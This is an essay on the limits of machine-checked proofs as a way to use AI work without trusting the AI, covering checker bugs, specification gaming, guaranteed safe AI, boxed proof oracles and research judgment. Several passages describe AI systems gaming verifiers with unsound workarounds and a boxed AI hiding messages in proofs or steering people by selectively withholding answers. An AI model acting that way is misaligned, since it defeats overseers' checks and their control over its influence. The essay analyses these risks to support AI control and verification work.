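# Research judgment, problem selection and strategic advice as work that proofs cannot certify

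## What does a machine-checked proof certify?

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical proof written in a formal language and verified step by step by a small computer program. Mathematicians and software engineers have produced such proofs for decades, though doing so takes a lot of labour. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence are now interested in them because they offer a way to use an AI's work without trusting the AI. If a theorem's proof passes the checker, nobody needs to know how the AI found it or whether the AI's goals are benign. However, much valuable intellectual work, such as recommending which disease to study first or advising a government about a treaty, includes no formal statement that a checker could test. How much of AI's usefulness proofs can secure depends on how much work is of this kind, which in turn depends on what a checker does.

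### Statements, proofs and kernels

A formal statement is a sentence in a language whose rules are exact enough for a computer to apply. Freer and Subramanian (2026) give a small example in *Lean*, the notes to an MIT lecture. A number n is defined as odd if there is a whole number k such that n = 2k + 1. The statement that 3 is odd is then written "odd(3)", and its proof consists of the number k = 1 and the calculation 3 = 2·1 + 1. Proofs of serious theorems can run to millions of lines, but each step likewise applies a fixed rule to axioms, definitions or earlier results.

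A proof assistant is software in which people write such statements and proofs. Lean, which dates from 2013, is the one most mathematicians use. Its main library, Mathlib, held 266,437 theorems in March 2026. Most of the software in and around a proof assistant helps people search for a proof. It includes programs called tactics that fill in routine steps, tools for finding relevant theorems and, increasingly, AI systems. However the proof is found, the result is a proof term, a complete record of the argument. A component called the kernel then checks whether the term proves the statement.

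Only the kernel needs to be right for the verdict to be right. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, explains that tactics don't need to be trusted, because they only produce terms for the kernel to check. The kernel rejects a faulty term whether it came from a faulty tactic, a careless student or a hostile AI. Researchers call this design rule the de Bruijn criterion, and it works because a kernel can be small. Lean's has about 8,000 lines of code, by Freer and Subramanian's count. The kernel of HOL Light, an older proof assistant, has only several hundred, according to *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019). People can inspect a program of that size, but nobody can inspect a large neural network in the same way.

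The arrangement also depends on checking a proof being easier than finding one. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding one may take exceptional talent or a great deal of computing power. Checking takes a single pass through the finished text. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) cite a checker for the proof system Metamath that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. They base a safety proposal on this difference. AI systems, which could write programs and proofs but never the checker, would have to prove that their programs and recommended actions are safe. People could then validate those proofs "independent of the alignment status of the AGIs which generated them". (Alignment is the match between an AI's goals and human ones; an AGI is an AI with general abilities at or above the human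 level.)

### Errors in the checker

The claim is logically sound. In practice, relying on it means trusting the checker and the software around it instead of the AI, and that software has had errors.

In their reference manual, Lean's developers distinguish honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead. They class unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, though the AI need not intend to deceive. Freer and Subramanian note that a language model will find workarounds that get its code accepted, whether or not they are sound. For honest attempts, the developers consider the tick in the editor enough. A more careful user also checks that the theorem depends on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. For malicious attempts, the developers recommend a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem's statement in a separate, trusted file.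 The tool then builds the submitted proof in isolation, replays it through Lean's kernel, an independent checker or both, and confirms that it proves the statement in the trusted file.

In July 2026 even this procedure turned out to be flawed. According to the release note from Lean (2026), a malicious program could get the kernel to accept a proof of "False", from which every other statement follows. The independent checker nanoda did not share this bug but had recently had a different one, and Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel bug, constructed a proof that exploited both. According to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the attack needed both bugs, and users with current versions of both programs were safe.

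A second case, from September, shows why the list of axioms matters. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof, a few lines long, that Lean accepted. Anthropic's genuine formalization of the same theorem takes 13 million lines. The fault lay outside the kernel. For one text-handling function, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string, while the compiled version gave the whole original text. These two results contradict each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. But the proof depended on an added axiom that the compiler's answer was correct, and the command that lists axioms exposed it at once. The developers fixed the last of the problem within five days.

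Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that even the most powerful AGI could not fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem. That is true if the checker is correct, but the checkers in use in 2026 were not always correct. Their errors are manageable because the code is short, independent versions can cross-check one another, and people can recheck every old proof after a bug is fixed. The rest of the argument assumes a correct checker, since the more important limits remain even then.

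### A sorting program that returns nothing

Proofs can concern computer programs as well as numbers. The statement to prove is then a formal specification, a precise account of what the program's output must satisfy. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts lists of numbers and writes this specification:

for every list xs, sort(xs) is in non-decreasing order.

An AI submits a program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list. An empty list has no two elements out of order, so it counts as sorted. The proof that the output is sorted is trivial, and the kernel correctly accepts it, even though the program is useless.

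A tempting repair is to require that the output be as long as the input. That fails too. A slide from the University of Washington's *Another classic mis-specification* has a program that overwrites an array of n numbers with 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n, which gives an output of the right length, in perfect order, with the wrong contents. The specification has to tie the output to the input:

for every list xs, sort(xs) is in non-decreasing order, and sort(xs) is a permutation of xs.

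A permutation of a list has the same elements, each the same number of times. For the input 3, 1, 2, the empty list now fails, as does every other output except 1, 2, 3. *Specifications in Practice*, a chapter of an online programming course, writes this version in Lean and proves that a standard sorting method satisfies it. The specification doesn't limit running time, so a program that needed a century to sort a million numbers would still pass. If the items are employee records sorted by salary, two people with equal pay can appear in either order, and an office that cares about that order must add another clause.

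The failure in this textbook example also occurs in practice. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications and had language models write programs for them, with proofs. Many of the specifications were machine-translated from one programming language to another. In a random sample of these, the researchers found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy, either because the translation had lost part of the meaning or because the human author of the original had left out part of what the plain-language description asked for. The researchers also inspected a random sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from a different language. These percentages are rough, because the sample had only five solutions for each language and source.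 The models had not cheated in these cases, since the specifications were valid tasks, in the researchers' words "just different tasks than originally intended".

A good specification can also be narrower than its readers assume. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how an AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that, for any data under a gigabyte and at every compression level, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original. That is what a user most needs from a compression program, but the theorem does not establish that the compressed data is any smaller. A pair of programs that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it.

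### What the certificate covers

A machine-checked proof therefore certifies that a statement follows from a given set of axioms and definitions. Within that scope, it provides about as strong an assurance as people have ever had. Three matters fall outside that scope.

A machine-checked proof does not certify statement fidelity, which is whether the formal statement expresses what people meant. Lean's manual treats the validity of a proof and the meaning of its statement as separate questions, and Freer and Subramanian call the gap between them specification risk. Their example is the calculus rule that the derivative of x^p is p·x^(p−1). Mathlib states the rule without any conditions, although the square root has no derivative at zero. The theorem is correct because Mathlib assigns the value 0 to any derivative that does not exist. A reader who did not know this convention would take the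 theorem to mean more than it does. The risk grows when an AI writes the statement as well as the proof.

The certificate also does not indicate whether a theorem is important. The kernel accepts a proof of "odd(3)" in the same way as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and nothing in either proof term shows that the first theorem is a classroom exercise and the second occupied mathematicians for three and a half centuries.

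Finally, a machine-checked proof does not certify that its assumptions hold in the physical world. An engineer can prove that a bridge will carry a load, given equations for how steel bends, but has to take measurements to find out whether the steel on site bends that way.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most developed proposal for proof-like assurance about real-world effects is guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) brought under one framework. It has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect their surroundings, including uncertainties. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that, according to the world model, the AI meets the specification, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't. For a self-driving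 car, the specification might be a ranked set of rules about collisions and lawful driving, and the world model would cover the vehicle's other components, the weather and the behaviour of other road users. The driving system itself can still be an opaque neural network.

Each component comes in grades. World models range from none at all, through learned simulators that nobody can inspect, to models proven to faithfully abstract the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of a panel of judges to a hypothetical encoding of everything humans might want in every context. Verifiers range from ad hoc testing to full proof.

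The guarantee holds only relative to the world model, as Dalrymple and colleagues show with a simple calculation. Suppose an AI's plan provably stays safe for n steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the plan is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37% if ε is one in a thousand and 99.9% if ε is one in a million, although the proof is flawless in both cases. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on ε, which is a fact about the world that no kernel can check.

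*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the framework, quotes Andrew Dickson's observation that the formal guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander covered its onboard software but not the physical landing. Its reply is that a model can be cautious instead of exact. A model that specifies only that a temperature is below 50 degrees can support a sound guarantee without predicting the temperature. A monitor can also compare the running system with the model and switch to a conservative backup when they differ. This is a good answer for machinery, where engineers can measure how hot a part gets, but someone must still establish that the true temperature stays below 50. For an economy or an electorate, it is hard to see what the corresponding safe bound would be.

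The specification becomes harder to write in the same places. Tegmark and Omohundro would have humans write it with AI assistance, and they begin with easy cases, such as a computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a much harder one, a chatbot that never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the person and the circumstances, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. The word "harm" also has disputed borderline cases. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

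### Judgment

Judgment here means choosing which problems to work on, interpreting a body of evidence, and advising people on what to do. A mathematician uses it when dropping one conjecture for another, and an epidemiologist uses it when deciding whether a pattern in hospital records reflects a drug's effect or the kind of patient who receives it. The value of such work depends on more than whether a stated conclusion follows from stated premises, and usually nobody has a formal specification to check it against.

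The definition applies to individual pieces of work rather than to professions or whole documents. Programming involves many proofs, but it took judgment to notice that a sorted list should keep its original elements. A memo on whether to fund a vaccine may contain a cost calculation that a proof assistant could verify, but deciding which trial to believe and whether to spend the money would still require judgment.

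## Could an AI that outputs only proofs change the world's strategic situation?

The limits on what proofs can certify would matter less if proofs alone could deal with the greatest risks from AI. In the AI risk literature, a pivotal act is an action that decisively removes the danger from unsafe advanced AI, for example by making it impossible for anyone to build such a system. A proof oracle is a hypothetical powerful AI whose only permitted outputs are proofs that a checker accepts. If a proof oracle made a pivotal act possible, people could remove the danger without trusting an AI's judgment on anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, argues that nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would make such an act possible. Other writers have suggested uses for a proof oracle that might come close to a pivotal act, and the cryptographic discoveries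 of late 2026 tested one of these suggestions.

### How much a proof oracle can convey

Restricting an AI to proofs is meant to leave it as few choices as possible. An AI that writes prose can choose its words to manipulate the reader. An AI that writes proofs still has some freedom, because a theorem usually has many valid proofs, and a proof of a million lines has plenty of room for a hidden message. In the strictest design, therefore, nobody reads the proof. The AI runs in a "box", a computer whose only connection to the outside is a proof checker. The checker outputs a single bit, "accepted" or "not accepted", and deletes the proof. People choose the statement to be proved. The AI cannot get a false statement accepted, because no proof of it exists, so its only choice is whether to confirm a true one.

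People can extract the design of a machine one bit at a time through a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose a design is a string of zeros and ones, and a formal specification states which strings are acceptable. People first find the length, n, of the shortest acceptable design. They then ask whether an acceptable design of that length starts with 0. If one does, they ask about 00, and if none does, they ask about 10. After n steps they have every digit of the acceptable design of that length that comes first in dictionary order. The specification fixes every digit in advance, so the AI has no influence on the design.

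Negative answers are harder to check. The AI can prove that an acceptable design starts with 0 by showing the checker one example, but to prove that none does, it has to rule out every candidate, and that proof may be too long to check. Interactive proofs make this easier. The checker gives the AI a series of random challenges, and if the AI's answer is false, it will almost certainly fail one of them. A theorem of complexity theory, IP = PSPACE, implies that a fast checker can use this method to confirm the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the solution takes. The AI may still have to do an enormous amount of computation.

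Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a more direct version, in which the AI submits a solution, a proof that it is correct and a proof that it is the only correct one. Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, people can instead bound the information in the AI's choice. With k acceptable solutions, the AI has k + 1 possible outputs, counting silence, so it conveys at most log₂(k + 1) bits. That is one bit for a unique solution and about ten bits for a thousand.

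The AI can still influence people by declining to answer. If it can answer twenty questions, it can choose among 2²⁰, or about a million, patterns of answering and declining. It could withhold some answers so that people ask different questions and end up with a plan that suits the AI. People could prevent this by committing to all their questions beforehand, but then they would need to know the whole plan before they started. Delays could also carry information, but people can prevent that by releasing every result at a fixed time. The box also doesn't protect against a bad specification.

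### The missing theorem

Yudkowsky's objection is that he knows of no theorem whose proof would save the world, not that the box would be unsafe. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, a forum essay that disagrees with him, quotes him from a debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. If outputting a machine-readable proof could save the world, Yudkowsky said, that "would immediately trump everything else as the obvious line of research". He imagined aliens who promise an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a well-known problem in number theory. He thought an AI might find such a proof through a great store of shallow patterns and a very deep search, without becoming the kind of system that pursues goals in the world. He was not certain, because human mathematicians constantly set themselves goals and subgoals, and that skill may carry over to other matters. But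 he thought it plausible enough to be worth pursuing if there were such a theorem to prove.

Yudkowsky also has a general reason to expect that none exists. He argues that an AI that merely does no harm does not help, because a less careful developer will soon build a harmful one. Stopping every other developer takes a great deal of power, and an AI that provides that power must use knowledge of the world that people lack, since otherwise they could act without it. People therefore cannot foresee the effects of its output by inspecting it. He compares this to showing the plans of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not understand why cold air comes out, because the design relies on physical laws unknown at the time.

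Machine-checked proofs are an exception to the claim that people cannot check what they could not have produced. But a proof that an air conditioner cools a room would assume gas laws that a thirteenth-century reader had no reason to believe. Yudkowsky's conclusion rests on this general argument and on years of unsuccessful searching, so one good example would refute it. The example would have to be a formal question that people cannot answer unaided and whose answer would let them stop the development of unsafe AI.

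### Money, codebreaking and a list of twenty problems

*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* proposes a plan rather than a single theorem. The first step is to use a theorem-proving AI to make more than $100 billion in finance, materials science, nuclear energy and other fields where mathematics is profitable. The money would fund an international intelligence organization that looks for dangerous AI research, and the AI would help by breaking widely used codes and finding exploitable software flaws. Diplomacy would then produce an international ban and an agreement to limit computing power. The essay puts the annual budgets of the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Central Intelligence Agency at $10 billion and $15 billion, so $100 billion would pay for both for four years.

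A commenter objected that these are two plans, one to make a lot of money and another to save the world with it. The author agreed, and accepted that the most likely source of the money might be a very rich backer. With such a backer, much of the plan no longer involves the AI. The remaining work is mostly persuading governments, which the author admits having thought about much less.

Codebreaking is the strongest example of how such an AI could change the world's strategic situation. The task has an exact formal statement (given a public key, find the matching private key), and anyone can quickly check an answer by trying the key. A cipher is a mathematical object, so breaking one requires no model of markets or human bodies.

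Logan Zoellner's *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* lists twenty uses to refute the claim that theorem provers would not help with alignment at all. Zoellner's oracle is more capable than the one defined above because it can also translate problems stated as loosely as those in a mathematics competition into formal specifications. Commenters replied that this translation is the hard part for most of the items. One item defines an AI as aligned if simulated copies of all living people, given unlimited time to study the world it created, would agree that it is. No physical computer could run that test, and a commenter doubted that it would be adequate, since a world might look good to its judges without being good. Another item asks for the trading algorithm with the highest returns on past market data. This is easy to specify, but a program that had memorized the old prices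 would meet the specification and could lose money the next day.

A few items are precise and would be valuable. One is the best possible chip for a given AI task, although Zoellner thinks faster AI development is bad and mainly wants to know how much faster it could get. Another is the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The conjecture can be stated formally in a line or two, but Zoellner includes it only because the mathematics needed to prove it might be useful for alignment.

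The list also includes an encryption scheme that no future AI can break. For a practical public-key cipher, a full proof of security would settle P versus NP, the problem of whether every question whose answers can be checked quickly can also be answered quickly. A commenter noted that even unbreakable encryption gives no protection if an AI can read the message from the recipient's memory. Zoellner estimated that two or three of the twenty uses would be practical with systems built before the singularity, the point at which AI progress becomes explosive. None of the precise uses would stop anybody from building unsafe AI.

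### Models of the physical world

More decisive acts would probably involve machines or organisms, and a proof about those needs a model of the physical world. Andrew Dickson, the critic Ammann was replying to, thinks adequate models are infeasible for the threats that matter most. One of his examples is a DNA synthesizer with a proof that it cannot produce anything dangerous. He argues that scientists would have to simulate an entire human body for years to predict what a new virus does to people. In 2022 a leading simulation covered twenty minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson adds that a buyer could not easily tell whether their machine was the one the proof described.

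Ammann argues that we could guarantee a virus will not infect humans by modeling how each protein it makes interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a tiny patch of cell membrane. If no pair lets the virus in, it cannot infect anyone. The test would err on the side of safety, rejecting some useful gene therapies. It replaces an impossible simulation of a body with a very long list of small physical problems, which is a real gain, although Ammann concedes that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities. The scheme also depends on a choice about what counts as danger, and this test would pass a virus that destroyed wheat. For the machine on the bench, Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware.

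The two disagree less than the exchange suggests. Ammann considers the approach suitable for systems that science understands well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but grants that it is unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, as much of politics does. Ammann still expects strategic benefits within this narrower range, and the most interesting concerns treaties. If countries that distrust one another could each verify that a computing cluster had used no more than an agreed amount of computation to train a model, a limit on AI development would become easier to enforce. Their governments would still have to want such a limit and decide where to set it.

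### Verified software

Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, avoids most of the modelling problem by concentrating on software. He would have the most powerful neural networks discover new algorithms and write them as ordinary programs, with proofs of the kind that he and Omohundro had proposed, and would never deploy the networks themselves. If the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, Tegmark says, people would ask him to write the program and then verify it, rather than put him at the controls. In tests Tegmark reported that year, language models produced a verified program from a specification in 82% of cases in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The success rate for the easier task of proving that an existing program meets its specification rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

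Verified software could have considerable strategic value, because many attacks on computers exploit programming errors. Ammann argues that it might free defenders from racing to fix bugs as attackers find them. Tegmark's larger hope depends on the conjecture that more intelligent networks can turn a larger share of their knowledge into code. His evidence is that cats cannot write programs, while people can write down a modest fraction of what they know. That comparison does not show how far the trend continues, or whether it extends to knowledge such as when a flight is worth making.

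Tegmark's group is also verifying the messaging app Signal, which illustrates a different limit. Such an app's security depends on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. If somebody finds a fast way to solve them, the program will still meet its specification, but outsiders will be able to read the messages.

### The cryptographic findings of late 2026

AI systems proved large numbers of theorems in 2026. OpenAI's October release alone contained 722 papers, around 45% of them with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). None of these theorems enabled anyone to stop others from building unsafe AI. The mathematical results that alarmed governments were in cryptography, the field that *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* had chosen for its intelligence agency.

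On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical objects behind several new encryption standards. These standards are "post-quantum", meaning they should withstand quantum computers far larger than any that exist. Unreleased AI models had found a quantum algorithm that solves some of the underlying problems in quasi-polynomial time. For very large problems, this is far faster than cryptographers had thought possible.

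An invented example shows why the word "large" matters. Suppose an old method takes 2ⁿ steps on a problem of size n, and a new one takes 2 to the power (log₂ n)³. At n = 4,096, the new method needs 2¹⁷²⁸ steps and the old one needs 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. At n = 1,024, the exponents are nearly equal, at 1,000 and 1,024. At n = 256, the new method needs 2⁵¹² steps and the old one only 2²⁵⁶. A theorem that the new method is faster for all sufficiently large n would be true, but it would make no difference to anyone who uses keys of size 256.

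The real case is similar. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of independent cryptographers, reports that at the sizes now in use, the new attack needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. The papers came with Lean formalizations, which can confirm a result about growth rates. But Number 10's blog post *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) cautions that formal correctness does not establish every published claim, and that an asymptotic improvement does not imply a practical attack.

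The cryptographers relied on judgment to advise users on what to do. CIRG thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack in the near future, but could not say whether these would ever threaten the standards. It recommended that organizations continue moving to post-quantum encryption, choose the highest security level they can support, and build systems that let them replace algorithms quickly. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised people who already use the affected standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake during a hasty change was the greater danger. He expected the standards bodies to need weeks or months to work out the implications.

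The other finding is more serious, and much less about it is public. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They do not affect the US post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. But Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the US government have identified the affected standards or disclosed whether the discovery breaks them or only weakens the assumptions behind them.

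This is the nearest thing so far to a mathematical output with strategic weight. It confirms the claim in *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* that cryptography offers formal questions whose answers matter to governments. Yudkowsky's claim also still holds, because finding a weakness in a cipher does not stop anyone from training a dangerous AI, and defenders can remove much of the weakness's value by changing ciphers. The models involved were not proof oracles, but a proof oracle could in principle have answered the same kind of question.

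### Whom to tell, what to withhold and when to migrate

Anthropic showed the lattice results to several cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later. But for the undisclosed weaknesses, both companies consulted the US government on what to reveal and when, and they are withholding their methods and the dates of discovery. This secrecy matters to the case for proofs because people can check a proof or a working attack only if they can see it. For these weaknesses, the public has to take the word of two companies and some government agencies.

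Those agencies struggled to convey how worried people should be. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay recount in *The world is not ending* (2026) that on 2 December the NSA called for encryption upgrades to be accelerated immediately, while the NSA and two other government bodies issued a statement the same day denying any "immediate and widespread threat". Rumours also circulated that AI was close to solving P versus NP. Cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared.

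*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes specialists who meanwhile tried to deduce the secret from the warnings. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common kinds of encryption, was affected. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, inferred from the NSA's wording that the most common elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than expected, but that RSA might serve for a while. Nobody has confirmed either view. A fuller announcement might have prevented some speculation, but it might also have helped attackers. GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026) describes CIRG, which twenty-one cryptographers had already formed to advise researchers on such disclosures.

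Some people would prefer that AI companies not do such research. The companies reply that laboratories outside the United States do it too, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time. That argument is reasonable if rivals would soon have found the same weaknesses, but weaker otherwise.

The timing of the migration depends on a similar guess. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their own switch to post-quantum encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. The NSA urges haste because adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later. If data must stay secret for x years, the migration takes y years and an adversary will be able to break the old encryption in z years, then some of the data is at risk whenever x + y is greater than z. If secrets must last ten years and the migration takes one, the old encryption must hold for at least eleven. The inequality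 is easy to prove. The data's owner can supply x and engineers can estimate y, but z depends on what other laboratories and governments will discover.

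## Why does judgment have no formal specification to check against?

Much advice has the same structure as the rule for when to change ciphers. A proof can cover the step that combines the inputs, but people still have to supply them.

### A choice among three projects

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, puts this in a general form. Let A be the set of available options. For each option a and each possible outcome o, let P(o | a) be the probability of o if someone chooses a, and let U(o) be a number expressing how good o is. The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility:

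EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

Once people have fixed a set of options A, probabilities P and a utility function U, the claim that option b is best becomes a formal statement: for every a in A, EU(a) ≤ EU(b), where EU is expected utility. A proof assistant can check a proof of that statement, but it cannot check whether A includes every option worth considering, whether P is well founded or whether U is the right goal.

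A hypothetical foundation can fund one of three influenza projects, which all cost the same. It measures value in thousands of years of healthy life, and a failed project is worth nothing.

| Project | Chance of success | Value if successful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal vaccine | 5% | 1,000 | 50 |
| Faster test | 60% | 60 | 36 |
| Better antiviral drug | 30% | 100 | 30 |

The vaccine ranks first. But suppose a virologist who has worked on such vaccines puts the chance of success at 3%. The vaccine's expected value then drops to 30, below the faster test's 36. A proof assistant would certify both rankings without contradiction, because each proof assumes a different chance of success for the vaccine.

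A proof can also establish that the vaccine ranks first exactly when its chance of success is above 3.6%. The foundation then knows it should focus on that chance, but it still needs an estimate. Past results might provide one if there were enough of them. To distinguish a 3% success rate from a 5% one by counting successes, the foundation would need roughly 400 comparable projects, and it is unlikely to find that many that resemble a universal vaccine.

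Probability theory constrains P only loosely. It requires the chances of success and failure to add up to 100%, and both 5% and 95% and 3% and 97% meet that requirement. It also fixes how people should revise their estimates given new evidence. Suppose a pilot study gives a good result two times in three if the vaccine will work and one time in three if it won't. After a good result, someone who started at 5% should move to 9.5%, and someone who started at 3% should move to 5.8%. Both then favour the vaccine. After a bad result, they should move to 2.6% and 1.5%, and both favour the test. Either result would settle the choice, although the two people would still disagree about the probability. But they would first have to agree on how informative the pilot is, which is another judgment.

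The other inputs matter as much. Suppose nobody thought of improving ventilation in schools, which has a 50% chance of producing 150 units of value. Its expected value of 75 is higher than any in the table, although the theorem about the three listed projects remains true. Or suppose the foundation will lose its donors unless it shows some success soon. It might then care only about the chance of success, and the vaccine would rank last at either estimate.

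### When checking is easier than finding

The case for relying on proofs depends on checking an answer being easier than finding it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) illustrates this with two 1,000-digit prime numbers. Recovering the primes from their product alone is practically impossible, but anyone given the right pair can confirm it in a split second. The pair and a formal proof are both certificates, short pieces of evidence that let people check an answer quickly.

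NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate. Much of the intuition that checking is easier than finding comes from this class, so it is a poor guide to questions outside it. A slight change to Cook's example can make checking harder than finding. It is easy to produce a number with exactly two large prime factors, but someone who receives only the number has no known fast way to confirm that it has exactly two. Asking for the factors as well solves this problem. People can similarly protect themselves against much obscure AI work by rejecting any that comes without evidence they can follow.

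That remedy works only if a certificate exists. Consider a delivery driver who must make a round trip of 20 stops. The certificate for the claim "there is a route under 300 kilometres" is the route itself. The claim "no route is shorter than this one" covers about 60 quadrillion routes. Computers can often prove such claims by ruling out large groups of routes at once, and interactive proofs could in principle spare the checker most of the work. But these methods depend on the 20 stops and the distances between them, which define every possible route and its length.

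Calling a research direction the best one means comparing it with every alternative, and nobody has a list of the alternatives. Some of them use methods that no one has invented, and describing such a method well enough to list it would be a large part of inventing it. More computing power doesn't help, because nobody can write down the computation to run. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) classes steering a body of research as a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning one that lacks clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

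Chess lies between problems that have a usable formal specification and problems that have none. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, observes that the rules define the best move in principle, but that working it out is impractical. A chess program therefore maximizes an approximate score for the position, and the highest-scoring move can be much worse than the best move. A correct proof that the program had maximized its score would be of limited use to the player, because it would not show that the move was the best one.

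Criticism is often easier to check than praise. A reviewer can show that a piece of software is insecure with a single input, whereas the claim that it has no flaws covers all inputs. Similarly, a critic of the foundation's plan can show that the list was incomplete by naming the ventilation project, though showing that ventilation is the better choice again requires a probability and a value.

### Wicked problems, theory choice and tacit knowledge

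Several writers argued decades ago that important choices lack a decisive test. Their arguments bear on different parts of the formula.

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, were mainly concerned with goals. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973), they called the problems of social policy "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems of mathematics or chess. People can tell when they have solved a tame problem, but a wicked problem has no such stopping point, because a plural society has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity to measure a policy against. They concluded that policies "cannot be meaningfully correct or false".

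They also argued that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation, because the information people need to understand it depends on the solutions they have in mind. A planner who thinks of relieving traffic by building a road will count cars, while one who thinks of charging drivers will ask who can afford to pay. To describe the problem fully, a planner would need to list every conceivable solution. In the formula's terms, nobody can complete A before starting work. Nautilus Institute's *Ten Criteria for Wicked Problems* treats the criteria as frustrations that two planners had met in practice, and considers this one treatable. That seems right for many problems, where people can begin with a rough formulation and revise it as new options occur to them, though the dispute over goals is harder to resolve this way.

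Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, found a similar difficulty in the choice between scientific theories. Kuhn's *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* lists five standard marks of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness in producing new findings. Scientists share these criteria but can reasonably disagree about how to apply each one and what to do when the criteria conflict.

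Kuhn's main example is the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Earth at the centre, and Copernicus's, with the Sun there. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, since a stationary Earth was part of the accepted explanation of how stones fall and water pumps work. Which system was simpler depended on how simplicity was measured. Predicting a planet's position took about as much calculation in either system, but Copernicus needed only one circle per planet to explain the broad pattern of the planets' movements, while Ptolemy needed two. Kuhn concluded that proof cannot resolve such choices. Critics accused him of reducing science to mob psychology, which he called a total misunderstanding. He thought scientists had good reasons for their choices, but that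 those reasons did not dictate a single answer.

Marcoci and Nguyen explain in *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* that the philosopher Samir Okasha reached an even stronger conclusion. He argued that Kuhn's criteria cannot determine a choice at all, by applying Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Majority voting, for example, can fail to produce a winner. Suppose accuracy ranks three theories X, Y, Z, simplicity ranks them Y, Z, X, and scope ranks them Z, X, Y. Then two of the three criteria put X above Y, two put Y above Z, and two put Z above X. Marcoci and Nguyen's reply to Okasha draws on the subjective elements that Kuhn had himself described. More simply, a scientist can avoid the problem by giving each theory a numerical score on each criterion and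 each criterion a weight, since Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, but the criteria do not fix the weights.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, studied an earlier step, the choice of a problem to work on. In *Problem Solving*, Polanyi (1957) argued that recognizing a problem that is solvable and worth solving is itself a discovery. An investigator who chooses too hard a problem wastes colleagues' effort and the project's money, but one who chooses a safe problem may waste talent on mediocre results. The investigator therefore has to weigh the team's ability against a difficulty nobody has yet seen, and guess whether the solution will be worth the effort and money. These are estimates of P and U for a project whose methods and results are unknown.

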